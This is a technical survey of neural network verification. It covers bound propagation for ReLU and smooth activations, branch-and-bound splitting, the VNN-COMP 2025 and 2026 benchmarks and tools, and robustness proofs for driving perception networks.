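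The networks are small and public, and the properties checked on them are meaningful to a pilot. A developer can run a new verifier on the same 186 queries used to test other tools and compare the results directly. This is a good reason to reuse the networks, but a new tool must then handle ReLU to be compared at all, and handling other activations does not improve its results on this test.

Newer test sets build on the same material. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles into ReLU networks using constructions inspired by the Reluplex paper. Relusplitter's proposers complain that many existing test sets are too easy or too hard and lack architectural variety, yet they rewrite networks from ACAS Xu and three other older sets. The rewritten networks still use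 ReLU and compute the same functions, but more of their neurons are unstable, which makes the problems harder.

### Enclosing a smooth curve between two lines

To bound a smooth activation, a verifier encloses its curve between two straight lines over the interval that the neuron's input can reach. For positive inputs the sigmoid bends downwards, so the chord joining the curve's two ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it. For negative inputs the curve bends upwards, so the chord lies above it and any tangent lies below. If the interval contains zero, the curve bends both ways. The tightest upper line may then start at the curve's left end and touch it on the right, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches it on the left.

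On the interval [−2, 2], the sigmoid rises from 0.119 to 0.881. The upper bounding line touches the curve at about x = 0.92 and has a slope of 0.204. The lower line has the same slope and lies 0.055 below it.

Suppose the verifier splits this neuron at 0. On [0, 2] the chord is 0.5 + 0.190x. It lies furthest below the curve at x ≈ 1.07, where the sigmoid is 0.744 and the chord 0.703, so the gap is about 0.041. The chord and the tangent parallel to it enclose the curve in a band of that height, only a quarter narrower than before the split. A second split, at 1, reduces the largest gap to 0.007 on [0, 1] and 0.012 on [1, 2]. Once the pieces are short, each further halving cuts the gap to about a quarter of its previous size, but it never reaches zero. Keeping it below 0.0001 across [−2, 2] takes 44 equal pieces.

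On the same interval, ReLU's triangle relaxation allows an output of 1 when the input is 0, where the true output is 0. That error is half of ReLU's output range on this interval, while the sigmoid's band is only 7 per cent of its range. But one split at 0 removes ReLU's error completely, which makes its enclosure tighter than the sigmoid's.

The sigmoid's early advantage depends on a narrow input interval. On [−10, 10], the two lines bounding the sigmoid are 0.48 apart, almost half its output range and about as loose as the ReLU triangle. Intervals tend to widen from layer to layer as errors build up, so a deep sigmoid network can lose the advantage before the bounds reach the output.

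### CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, and DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, pass such lines through a whole network. The calculation runs backwards from the output. If the quantity to bound from below is h = 2z₁ − 3z₂, the verifier replaces z₁ with its lower line and z₂ with its upper line, because z₂ has a negative coefficient. This gives a bound on h in terms of the inputs to those two neurons, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats the step for each layer until it reaches a bound that contains only the network's inputs:

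h(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + c.

If each coordinate of the input can change by at most ε, the right-hand side is smallest when every coordinate moves by ε in the unfavourable direction. The lower bound on h is therefore the value of the right-hand side at the original input, minus ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|). When h is the correct label's score minus another label's, a positive bound means that no input in the set can make the network prefer the other label.

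This procedure works for any activation that can be bounded by a pair of lines, not only ReLU, and smooth functions have many reasonable pairs. DeepPoly, for example, draws one line through each end of the sigmoid's curve, both with the curve's smallest slope on the interval. On [−2, 2], the band between the lines is 0.34 tall, about six times as tall as the one above.

A tight band for a single neuron does not guarantee better results for the whole network. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares CROWN and DeepPoly on networks that classify handwritten digits. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, the basic version of CROWN proved robustness for 53 of 100 images and DeepPoly for 30. On a tanh network of the same size, DeepPoly proved 38 and CROWN 18. Researchers generally treat the two methods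 as equivalent on ReLU networks, so developers of such methods face an extra design decision with smooth activations.

Later versions of CROWN automate much of this decision. α-CROWN tunes the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. β-CROWN adds the conditions created by branch and bound, such as "this neuron's input is positive", to the same calculation. Together they form α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and has won the competition in recent years.

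### Where to split a smooth function

Bound propagation treats all activations in much the same way, but branch and bound does not. According to Shi and colleagues, earlier work on branch and bound concentrated on ReLU because ReLU is piecewise linear. A ReLU has only one sensible place to split, at zero, whereas a verifier can split a smooth function anywhere.

Their method, GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, has to decide both where to split a function and which neuron to split next.

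GenBaB chooses the split points before verification begins. For many possible intervals, it looks for the point that gives the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and it stores the results in a lookup table. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and one table can be reused for any number of images.

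Computing the new bound for every possible split would take too long, so the verifier chooses a neuron by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound. An earlier rule for ReLU networks carried the change back only one step and left out the remaining linear terms. GenBaB instead saves a linear bound for each neuron in terms of the network's inputs and reuses it in the estimate, which therefore accounts for the whole path back to the input.

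Shi and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 1/255 of its range. They removed images that basic CROWN could already verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample, and kept at most 100 for each network. The table shows how many images were verified, with a limit of 300 seconds per image, for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. The middle column uses a generalised version of the older ReLU rule and always splits at the midpoint.

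| Activation | No splitting | Adapted ReLU rule | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 82 |

These results support the habit explanation more strongly than anything else in the paper. On the sine network, the adapted rule verified only five more images than no splitting, while the new rule for choosing neurons raised the number to 56 even with midpoint splits. Some of the apparent difficulty of smooth activations therefore came from using methods developed for ReLU. A few groups had already applied branch and bound to sigmoid and tanh networks, the first in 2020, but Shi and colleagues found no general framework.

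However, the networks in the table have only 400 neurons in those layers, and the advantage shrinks as the networks grow. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB verified 24 images for the sigmoid network and 22 for the sine network. On two of the eight digit networks, splitting did not improve on the result of α,β-CROWN without splitting, probably because the initial bounds were too loose. The comparison is also between methods on the same network, so it does not measure how much easier a ReLU network with the same accuracy would have been to verify.

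### Products and softmax

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent vision systems, contain a harder kind of nonlinearity. Their attention layers set how much each part of the input influences the others. Each layer computes two lists of numbers from the input and multiplies them to get scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer then multiplies the weights by a third list, also computed from the input. These multiplications are nonlinear because both factors depend on the input, whereas multiplying by fixed weights, as an ordinary layer does, is linear.

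The standard bounds for a product xy come from the fact that a product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. If x lies between l and u, and y between m and v, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

xy ≥ mx + ly − lm.

The two upper limits give another lower bound, xy ≥ vx + uy − uv, and pairing one variable's upper limit with the other's lower limit gives two upper bounds. GenBaB takes a weighted average of the two lower bounds and another of the two upper bounds, then adjusts the weights to tighten the result for the whole network.

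When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the lower bounds on xy are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. Both equal −1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0, so the error there is 1, the largest possible. Splitting x at zero halves the largest error to 0.5, and splitting y as well reduces it to 0.25 but creates four cases. In general, for x between l and u and y between m and v, the largest error is (u − l)(v − m)/4, which is zero only when x or y is fixed.

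Softmax is also difficult to verify because every weight depends on all the scores. For two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)). If both scores lie between −1 and 1 and a verifier bounds the top and bottom of the fraction separately, it obtains a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although a weight can never exceed 1. This range is too wide because separate bounds ignore that s₁ appears in both places. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s₁) shows that the weight is the sigmoid of s₁ − s₂. This difference lies between −2 and 2, so the true range is 0.119 to 0.881. With more than two scores, no such rewriting reduces softmax to a function of one variable.

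Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers with one or two layers. After filtering, 300 images remained across the four. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN verified 22 of them, and GenBaB verified 242. Most of this gain came from splitting ReLUs, which these transformers contain in the ordinary layers that follow attention. When Shi and colleagues allowed splits only on those ReLUs, the verifier still proved 235 images. Splitting the products, exponentials and other functions as well added seven.

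Splitting also helped little on LSTMs, recurrent networks which have no ReLUs and multiply sigmoid outputs by other changing values. On three of them, it raised the number of verified images from 107 to 118, out of 298 for which the attack had found no counterexample. Splitting smooth activations helped a great deal on the sine and GELU networks, but in networks with products, nearly all of the benefit came from ReLUs. A habit of using ReLU does not explain this difference.

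### How the competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) offers a way to measure the focus on ReLU. Its website traces it to a 2019 workshop, and researchers have held it every year since 2020. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related queries, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost.

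A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating tool teams vote for it. If fewer than half do, but at least one does, it enters the extended track.

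Tools can earn points in the competition without proving a property. SobolBox, one of the 2025 entrants, searches for a network's largest and smallest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can also fall back on a statistical method for large networks.

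### What the 2025 benchmarks contain

Of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, 17 use only piecewise linear operations, judging by the network types that Kaulen and colleagues list. Sixteen of these use ReLU, and the other, on traffic signs, uses the sign function, which consists of two flat pieces with a jump between them. The remaining eight benchmarks include sigmoids, sines, squares or transformers, usually alongside ReLU. None of them uses only sigmoid layers, and tanh does not appear in the list.

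The count probably understates the focus on ReLU. One of the eight, ml4acopf, checks a network that plans the operation of a power grid. The learned part contains only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. The sigmoids, sines and squares are in a second part, which calculates whether a plan violates the grid's physical limits. The proposers built this part into the network because the competition's file format could not express those functions.

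Researchers also fitted a problem to ReLU in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, where the task is to verify whether a learned controller keeps a small flying vehicle stable. Earlier work had described the vehicle's motion with general nonlinear equations. For the competition, the proposers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate those equations, so that ReLU was the only nonlinearity left. A proof on this benchmark therefore applies to the approximation, and researchers would have to bound the approximation error separately before the result applied to the original equations.

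The voting may strengthen the focus on ReLU. In the regular track, 12 of 16 benchmarks were piecewise linear, compared with five of nine in the extended track. There are few benchmarks, but this is the difference we would expect if developers voted for problems their tools could already handle.

The mathematical argument does not explain why ReLU is chosen over other piecewise linear functions. Leaky ReLU has the same advantage but appears in only one of the 25 benchmarks, alongside a squaring operation. Engineers commonly use ReLU in convolutional networks, so it is also common in the benchmarks.

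### Which tools depend on ReLU

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points. NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, came second with 1,430.2. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, came third with 1,228.4.

Most of the tools accept other activations, but some of their guarantees apply only to ReLU networks. The table covers five tools whose developers describe the activations they support, including one that first entered in 2026. The maximum score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

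| Tool | Activations | Score 2025 | Score 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions; also transformers | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| PyRAT | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others; complete only for ReLU-based networks | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NNV | ReLU, leaky ReLU, saturating linear functions, sigmoid, tanh | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| nnenum | Designed for ReLU networks | 740.3 | 489.3 |
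| Bright | ReLU only | – | 1,000.5 |

The two best general tools in the table, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, entered every benchmark in both years, so a lack of software that accepts smooth functions no longer explains why most benchmarks avoid them. Software that accepts these functions may still fail to prove properties of networks that use them, and transformers are the clearest example.

### The vision-transformer benchmark

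The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed a benchmark with two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. One has two layers and the other three, and they have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Both classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The team kept them shallow and narrow because larger ones would have been too difficult to verify.

They also replaced layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalization. Layer normalization rescales each set of values by its own mean and spread, which requires squares, a square root and a division. After training, batch normalization uses fixed constants, so a verifier can treat it as a linear operation.

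The properties are limited too. Each pixel value may change by at most 1/255 of its range, and a tool has 100 seconds for each image. The same competition includes VGG-16, a ReLU network with 138 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the larger transformer. The comparison is rough, because some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change and the benchmark has only 18 queries, but it shows how much the proposers had to shrink a transformer to make a useful test.

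### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the next edition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points in the regular track and all 600 in the extended track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

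The benchmarks became somewhat broader. The vision transformers, the power-grid networks and a small object detector that contains sigmoids all moved from the extended to the regular track, so at least half of the participants had voted for each. But the regular track also grew, from 16 benchmarks to 24, and the share with operations that are not piecewise linear rose only from a quarter to a little under a third. The organisers also added two ACAS Xu benchmarks to the extended track. Researchers again used these aircraft networks to try out something new, in this case a version of the file format that allows properties involving more than one network or more than one run of the same network.

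Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, shows that specialising in ReLU can still be competitive. It scored 1,000.5 points out of a possible 1,100 on its 11 listed benchmarks, slightly more than n2v, a new tool from Vanderbilt University that entered all the benchmarks and scored 984.5.

Another entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting by branch and bound. It proved 544 properties, just over a quarter as many as the winner. For several benchmarks, proposers had removed the images that basic CROWN could verify, which probably lowered that share. Even so, the gap suggests that splitting, where ReLU has its clearest advantage, matters a great deal for hard queries.

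Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and entered it in every benchmark. If researchers have stayed with ReLU partly because new software takes effort to write, that obstacle is becoming much smaller. However, Vibecheck uses established techniques, including slope optimisation for ReLU relaxations, and faster programming does not remove the mathematical difficulty of nonlinear operations such as multiplying two variables.

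### NNV3

NNV has been adding new kinds of network since its first version, and its development shows where a general tool meets its limits. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the tool's latest version. It represents a set of possible values as a star set, which consists of a centre c, a list of directions v₁ to v_m and linear limits on how far a point may move along each direction:

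x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m,  with Pα ≤ q.

A layer of weighted sums maps a star set exactly to another star set, because the tool only transforms the centre and the directions. An unstable ReLU cuts the set in two along a straight boundary, and each part becomes a star set. The tool can therefore compute the exact set of outputs for a ReLU network, although the number of pieces can grow exponentially. A sigmoid bends the set, and no finite collection of star sets describes the result exactly, so the tool has to enclose the result in a larger star set.

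Version 3 extends this representation to video, three-dimensional medical images and graphs, such as maps of a power network. It also covers uncertainty in the weights, which matters when engineers round them to save memory. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, allowing the weights of one layer to change by 0.2 per cent of their range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. NNV3 proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

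The list of activations is much narrower than the list of applications. It contains ReLU, leaky ReLU, two saturating linear functions, sigmoid and tanh, and the first four are piecewise linear. The table of supported network types does not include transformers. For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and gives a statistical guarantee. This mode works with any architecture, but it does not prove that every input in the set is safe.

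### How much each explanation accounts for

Mathematics explains most of the preference for piecewise linear networks over smooth ones in complete verification. A ReLU becomes exact after one split, while a sigmoid still has a gap of 0.041 after a split at 0, and no number of further splits closes it completely. The effect also appeared in the transformer experiments, where splits on ReLUs produced 213 of the 220 additional proofs. Habit would not produce this pattern, because a researcher starting today without any old benchmarks would find the same difference.

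Convention explains why the piecewise linear function is nearly always ReLU. Leaky ReLU has the same mathematical advantage, but 16 of the 17 piecewise linear benchmarks in 2025 use ReLU. Calling all of this habit would be slightly unfair, because verifiers are useful only if they handle the networks that engineers build. The word fits better when researchers still use ACAS Xu nine years after Reluplex, or rewrite old ReLU networks to get harder ones.

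For methods that rely on bounds alone, ReLU's mathematical advantage is small, and the focus on it is probably mostly habit. CROWN could handle sigmoid and tanh from the start, and on narrow intervals the lines that bound a sigmoid can be relatively tighter than ReLU's triangle. GenBaB's results suggest that simple networks with smooth activations looked harder to verify than they were because researchers had spent years refining rules for splitting ReLUs and much less time on other activations.

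Engineers have used transformers widely for years, often with GELU or similar activations instead of ReLU. If verification benchmarks simply followed engineering practice, they would include many more transformers by now. The few they do include are tiny or simplified, which suggests that attention is mathematically difficult to verify. The focus on ReLU therefore began largely because engineers were using it, but it has lasted in large part because the alternatives are difficult to verify.

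## Evidence that driving networks have been verified: perception

Several groups have applied verifiers to networks that interpret images of roads. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (preprint 2019, conference paper 2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network that Audi developed to compute an automated car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image. The other networks are benchmarks or research models, and most of the proofs about them concern small changes to single images.

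### Audi's waypoint network

A conventional driving system first detects objects and lane markings, then works out where the car can go. A direct perception network skips the detection step and computes something the controller can use directly, such as a waypoint. Audi's direct perception network was a hot standby (a backup) for the conventional system. Since it outputs a small piece of a path, it could also count as an end-to-end network.

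Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove, for example, that the network never steers the car strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right. The condition on the output is a linear inequality, which any verifier accepts. As with stop signs, the condition on the image can't be written that way. Size was also a problem, because such a network may take millions of pixels as input and contain millions of neurons.

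Dropping the condition on the image and letting every pixel take any value from 0 to 1 does not help. The verifier then always finds counterexamples, but they are images that no camera on a road would take, such as images without texture. Experts reject them, so the engineer learns nothing about how the network behaves on real bends.

### A classifier in place of the missing condition

The team therefore trained a second network, the input property characterizer. People label the training images according to whether the road bends to the right, and the characterizer learns to reproduce their labels. Its inputs are not pixels but the values of neurons near the output of Audi's network, which represent the image as a short list of high-level features. The stop-sign workaround in the survey by Wörmann and colleagues also used a second network to represent a concept, but the characterizer shares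 all its early layers with Audi's network.

Let n be the list of feature values that the early layers compute from an image. The remaining layers turn n into a waypoint g(n), and the characterizer turns the same n into a verdict h(n), which is 1 for a right-hand bend and 0 otherwise. The verifier then has to settle one question:

Is there an n in the set S with h(n) = 1 for which g(n) lies far to the left?

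This query involves only the last layers and the characterizer, so the size of the rest of the network no longer matters. Those last layers contain only ReLUs, which are piecewise linear, and batch normalization, which is linear after training. Cheng and colleagues could therefore turn the query into a mixed-integer program and get an exact answer, even though the network's developers had not built it for verification.

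### What the proof assumes about the earlier layers

If S contains every possible list of numbers, the proof needs no assumption about the early layers, because their output for any image must be in S. But S then also contains combinations of features that no image produces, and these usually include a counterexample. An engineer could instead compute S by passing bounds from the pixels through all the early layers. This is also sound, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything, and they still allow the images without texture.

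To construct S, Cheng and colleagues ran the training images through the network, recorded the values of each neuron in the chosen layer, and used the smallest and largest values as that neuron's limits. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 on the training images, the proof assumes that they will stay in that range on the road.

Separate limits for each neuron were often too loose, so the team also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. As a made-up example, suppose two features, a and b, both ranged from 0 to 1 in training, the waypoint lies 4(a − b) metres to the left, and the characterizer reports a right-hand bend whenever a + b is at least 1. The engineer wants to prove that the waypoint is never more than 2 metres to the left when the characterizer reports such a bend. With only the separate limits, a = 1 and b = 0 is a counterexample, because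 it puts the waypoint 4 metres to the left. If a − b never exceeded 0.3 in training, adding that limit reduces the maximum to 1.2 metres, so the property holds.

A set that comes from training images may leave out feature values that occur on the road. The proof therefore applies only to images whose feature values fall within the set's limits, and the car needs a monitor that checks every new image and raises a warning when a value falls outside them. Cheng and colleagues recommend such a monitor even without verification, because an unusual feature value may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions its designers intended. The practical value of the guarantee depends heavily on how often the monitor would raise a warning on a new drive, which the paper does not report.

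The proof also assumes that the characterizer labels every image correctly, both in the training data and outside it, which no trained classifier is guaranteed to do. Cheng and colleagues therefore give a weaker, statistical guarantee. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output was safe for any right-hand bends the characterizer missed in the training data.

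This number can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. If sharp right-hand bends make up 1 per cent of all images and the characterizer misses half of them, γ is only 0.5 per cent. The guarantee would hold with a probability of 99.5 per cent, yet the proof would leave out half of the sharp bends.

The shared early layers make this worse. Suppose they compute the features of a left-hand bend when the road bends right, perhaps because of a misleading shadow. The waypoint moves to the left, but the characterizer receives the same wrong features and detects no right-hand bend, so the proof does not cover the image. The features are also typical of a left-hand bend, so the monitor raises no alarm. The proof establishes that the last layers respond consistently to the features they receive, but testing is needed to check whether those features match the road.

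### What the study could and could not prove

The data came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany and covered different weather conditions and lanes. Under the assumptions above, the team proved that the network cannot steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right, but could not prove that the network never steers straight ahead in such a bend.

The unproved property matters more for safety than its wording suggests, because a car that drives straight on in a bend also leaves its lane, though later. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the proof failed because of a limitation of the network itself. The failure does not confirm this, because a counterexample here is a list of feature values, and there may be no image that produces them. Motorway bends are also gentle, so a waypoint straight ahead may sometimes be nearly correct.

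Other properties failed at an earlier stage. The characterizer trained to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network that only has to output a waypoint tends to discard information that does not affect the waypoint, so little of it remains in the last layers. Without a working characterizer, the engineer cannot state the property and therefore cannot prove it. The result may also indicate a problem with the network, which can hardly respond to a neighbouring car if its last layers contain no trace of one.

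The paper is four pages long and gives no layer sizes, running times or number of properties tried. But it shows that by 2020 researchers had proved a property of a network that a carmaker had developed for automated vehicles, and that the property concerned a whole class of road images. It does not show that the network ever drove a car on public roads.

### What a proof about small pixel changes covers

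Local robustness benchmarks start from one picture and allow each pixel value to change by at most ε, which avoids the problem of describing a road. A proof for a picture of a stop sign then shows that no sensor noise, brightness change or deliberate manipulation within that limit can make the network classify it as a different sign.

A robustness proof does not show that the network's original answer was correct. A network that misreads a speed limit of 80 as 30 can still be robust on that image. The proof also does not extend to the next picture of the same sign, taken a moment later from a metre closer.

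Even tiny movements of the camera fall outside the permitted changes. If a white lane marking has a brightness of 220 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the asphalt beside it 60, moving the image by one pixel changes the values along the edge by 160, whereas the largest ε in the traffic-sign benchmark below is 15. Rain, dirt on the lens and a sticker on the sign also change some pixels by far more than 15. The proof covers an enormous number of noise patterns that no driver would notice, but it applies only to small changes to a given image, and a car on the road encounters a great many different images.

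### Four benchmarks from the 2025 competition

The results tables of Kaulen and colleagues include four benchmarks related to driving. The table below shows how α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, performed on them.

| Benchmark | Network | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Three binarized classifiers | Every pixel value, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
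| YOLO | Small object detector | Every pixel value, within a bound | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| CCTSDB | Convolutional, with ReLU | Two input numbers | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Vehicle images | Image generator joined to a distance estimator | Distance and four noise values | 9 | 12 | 0 |

The tool settled 164 of the 177 queries, but slightly more than half of its answers were counterexamples. All four benchmarks are used to compare verifiers, and the competition report does not link any of the networks to a vehicle.

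### Traffic signs

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained the three traffic-sign classifiers on German road signs in 43 classes. The networks are binarized, meaning their weights, activations or both take only the values −1 and 1. Binarization saves memory and energy, which are scarce in a car. The networks use the sign function instead of ReLU.

The models take images of 64 × 64, 48 × 48 and 30 × 30 pixels and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. Eraşcu and Postovan picked three test images for each model and paired each image with each of the five values of ε, which gives 45 queries, each limited to eight minutes.

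No tool proved any of the 45 queries. α,β-CROWN, the only entrant with any result, found counterexamples to 43. The competition report does not say which two queries remained open, but there are only nine for each value of ε, so at least seven of the nine pictures have a neighbour that the network classifies differently even with ε = 1, presumably one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Eraşcu and Postovan's description mentions no training for robustness, and the sign function may add to the problem, because a tiny change in a neuron's input can flip its output from −1 to 1.

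These answers about driving-related networks are correct and useful, but they show that the networks violate the properties being checked. An ordinary attack can often find a counterexample too, so the benchmark is poor evidence that verification can show a sign classifier is safe.

A proof with an ε of 15 also does not cover the ways in which signs with the same meaning can differ between countries. The largest model classified 96.45 per cent of the German test images correctly, but only 88.17 per cent of the Belgian ones and 81.50 per cent of the Chinese ones, although Eraşcu and Postovan had kept only the classes that also exist in the German set.

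### Object detectors

YOLO ("you only look once") is a family of networks that find and label all objects in an image in one pass. The α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark from YOLO's second version and replaced the main part with a much smaller network to make verification easier. The detector takes colour images of 52 × 52 pixels, about 0.13 per cent of the pixels in a full high-definition frame. It divides each image into 13 × 13 cells and outputs five boxes per cell, each with a position, a confidence and scores for the possible labels. The full output is 845 boxes, described by 21,125 numbers.

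The property holds if, for every permitted change to the image, the network still outputs at least one box for the same object with confidence above a threshold. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 queries, NeuralSAT for 52 and PyRAT for 40, and no tool found a counterexample. The team had trained the network on manipulated images, which usually makes such proofs easier.

NNV reported 71 properties proved, more than α,β-CROWN's 61, but α,β-CROWN's figure is safer. The report does not specify where NNV used its statistical fallback instead of a proof. On a benchmark of small photographs in the same competition, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, but 19 of those counted as wrong when the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding.

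For a car, the property would be rather weak. As described in the paper that proposes it, the surviving box needs the right label but not the right position, so a pedestrian's box could move from the road to the pavement without violating the property. It also allows extra boxes, and falsely detected obstacles can make a car brake unnecessarily. The property applies to the network's raw output, before the usual step that merges overlapping boxes. The paper cites object detection in safety-critical applications as motivation but mentions no road images.

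CCTSDB is named after a Chinese collection of road images for detecting traffic signs. Its networks have about 100,000 parameters and use ReLU, max pooling and an operation that limits values to a range. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN each settled all 39 queries, proving 11 and finding counterexamples to 28. The 11 proofs are hard to interpret because neither the 2025 report nor the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues describes the benchmark. Both list an effective input dimension of 2, meaning that only two numbers vary in each query, so the properties cannot allow independent changes to every pixel. This may also explain why the tools could settle every query, since a verifier can split a two-dimensional input set into many small pieces.

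### Generated images of a vehicle ahead

The fourth benchmark comes closest to testing whether a network perceives the road correctly. Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University trained a generator to produce camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. Its inputs are the distance and four noise values that control the surroundings. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image and scores how real the image looks. The verifier treats the two networks as one.

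Each query limits the distance and the noise values to small ranges, and the property requires the estimated distance to stay within a range slightly wider than the distance range. For example, if the distance is between 20 and 21 metres, the property might require an estimate between 19.5 and 21.5 metres. The query includes every image produced by values within these ranges, so the proof covers changes that are meaningful on the road, such as a change in distance, and thousands of pixels may change together by large amounts.

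The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers. In 2025, three tools settled all 21 queries, with nine proofs and 12 counterexamples. In the 2026 version, the two best tools proved eight properties, refuted 12 and left one open. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, answered every query, but the organisers penalised two of its answers, its only penalties in the regular track. Those two answers show that an extensive search can still miss a counterexample even with just five inputs.

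The discriminator, which estimates the distance to the vehicle, was trained together with the generator, which draws the vehicle. A proof shows that the two agree within the stated range, but the generator may draw the vehicle too small and the discriminator may have learned the same error. To apply the result to a real camera, an engineer would have to show that the generator can produce every image the camera might take, or something close enough to it. The generated images are only 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, so they differ greatly from real camera images. Still, the design replaces thousands of pixels with five meaningful inputs, and the same approach lets verifiers handle camera-based steering.

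### Dashcam footage

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) takes its images from ROAD-R, a set of 22 dashcam videos filmed from an automated vehicle, in which people have marked the road users frame by frame. Two six-layer convolutional networks process each frame. One detects objects, with 97.2 per cent accuracy on test images, and the other selects an action for the car, with 96.3 per cent accuracy.

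The property covers both networks together. It is a set of safety and common-sense rules about objects and actions. For example, a rule might require the car to brake whenever the detector reports a red light. The verifier checks whether changing the pixels can make the networks break a rule they followed on the original frame.

The method proved robustness for 96.82 per cent of the test frames at the smallest of five perturbation sizes. The share fell to 92.68 and 82.64 per cent at the next two sizes, then to 6.21 per cent and zero at the two largest. Because the method relies on relaxations, the sharp drop may come from bounds that became too loose, from real failures, or from both.

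The rules make the result more relevant to driving than a fixed label would, but they leave a gap much like the one in the Audi study. If a perturbation hid the red light from the detector and the second network then output a decision to drive on, the rule about braking for a reported red light would still be satisfied. The researchers trained both networks for the experiment on selected frames from a public dataset, and neither was part of a vehicle.

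### Labelling every pixel

Many driving systems also use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a label such as road, pavement or pedestrian to every pixel. Images in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of urban road scenes, have about 2.1 million pixels, and the standard evaluation uses 19 labels. To prove that no label changes, a verifier has to bound 18 score differences for each pixel, or about 38 million per image, compared with 18 for a classifier that assigns one of 19 labels to the whole image.

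According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), formal methods can verify segmentation on toy datasets, but on large networks with high-resolution images they either do not scale or give bounds too loose to be useful. The paper adds that even the leading competitions have included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

Researchers who want guarantees for larger networks usually turn to statistics. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the image many times and takes the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with probability p, that label cannot change as long as the total change to the image stays below

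R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the total change is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. SegCertify, by Fischer and colleagues, applies the idea to segmentation.

The method works with any activation function because it uses only the network's outputs. The guarantee applies to the smoothed network, and it holds only with a chosen level of confidence because p is estimated from samples. It may also cover only very small changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. If the change is spread evenly over the 6.3 million colour values of a Cityscapes image, each value can change by about 0.03 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. If the change is confined to a few pixels, their values can change by much more.

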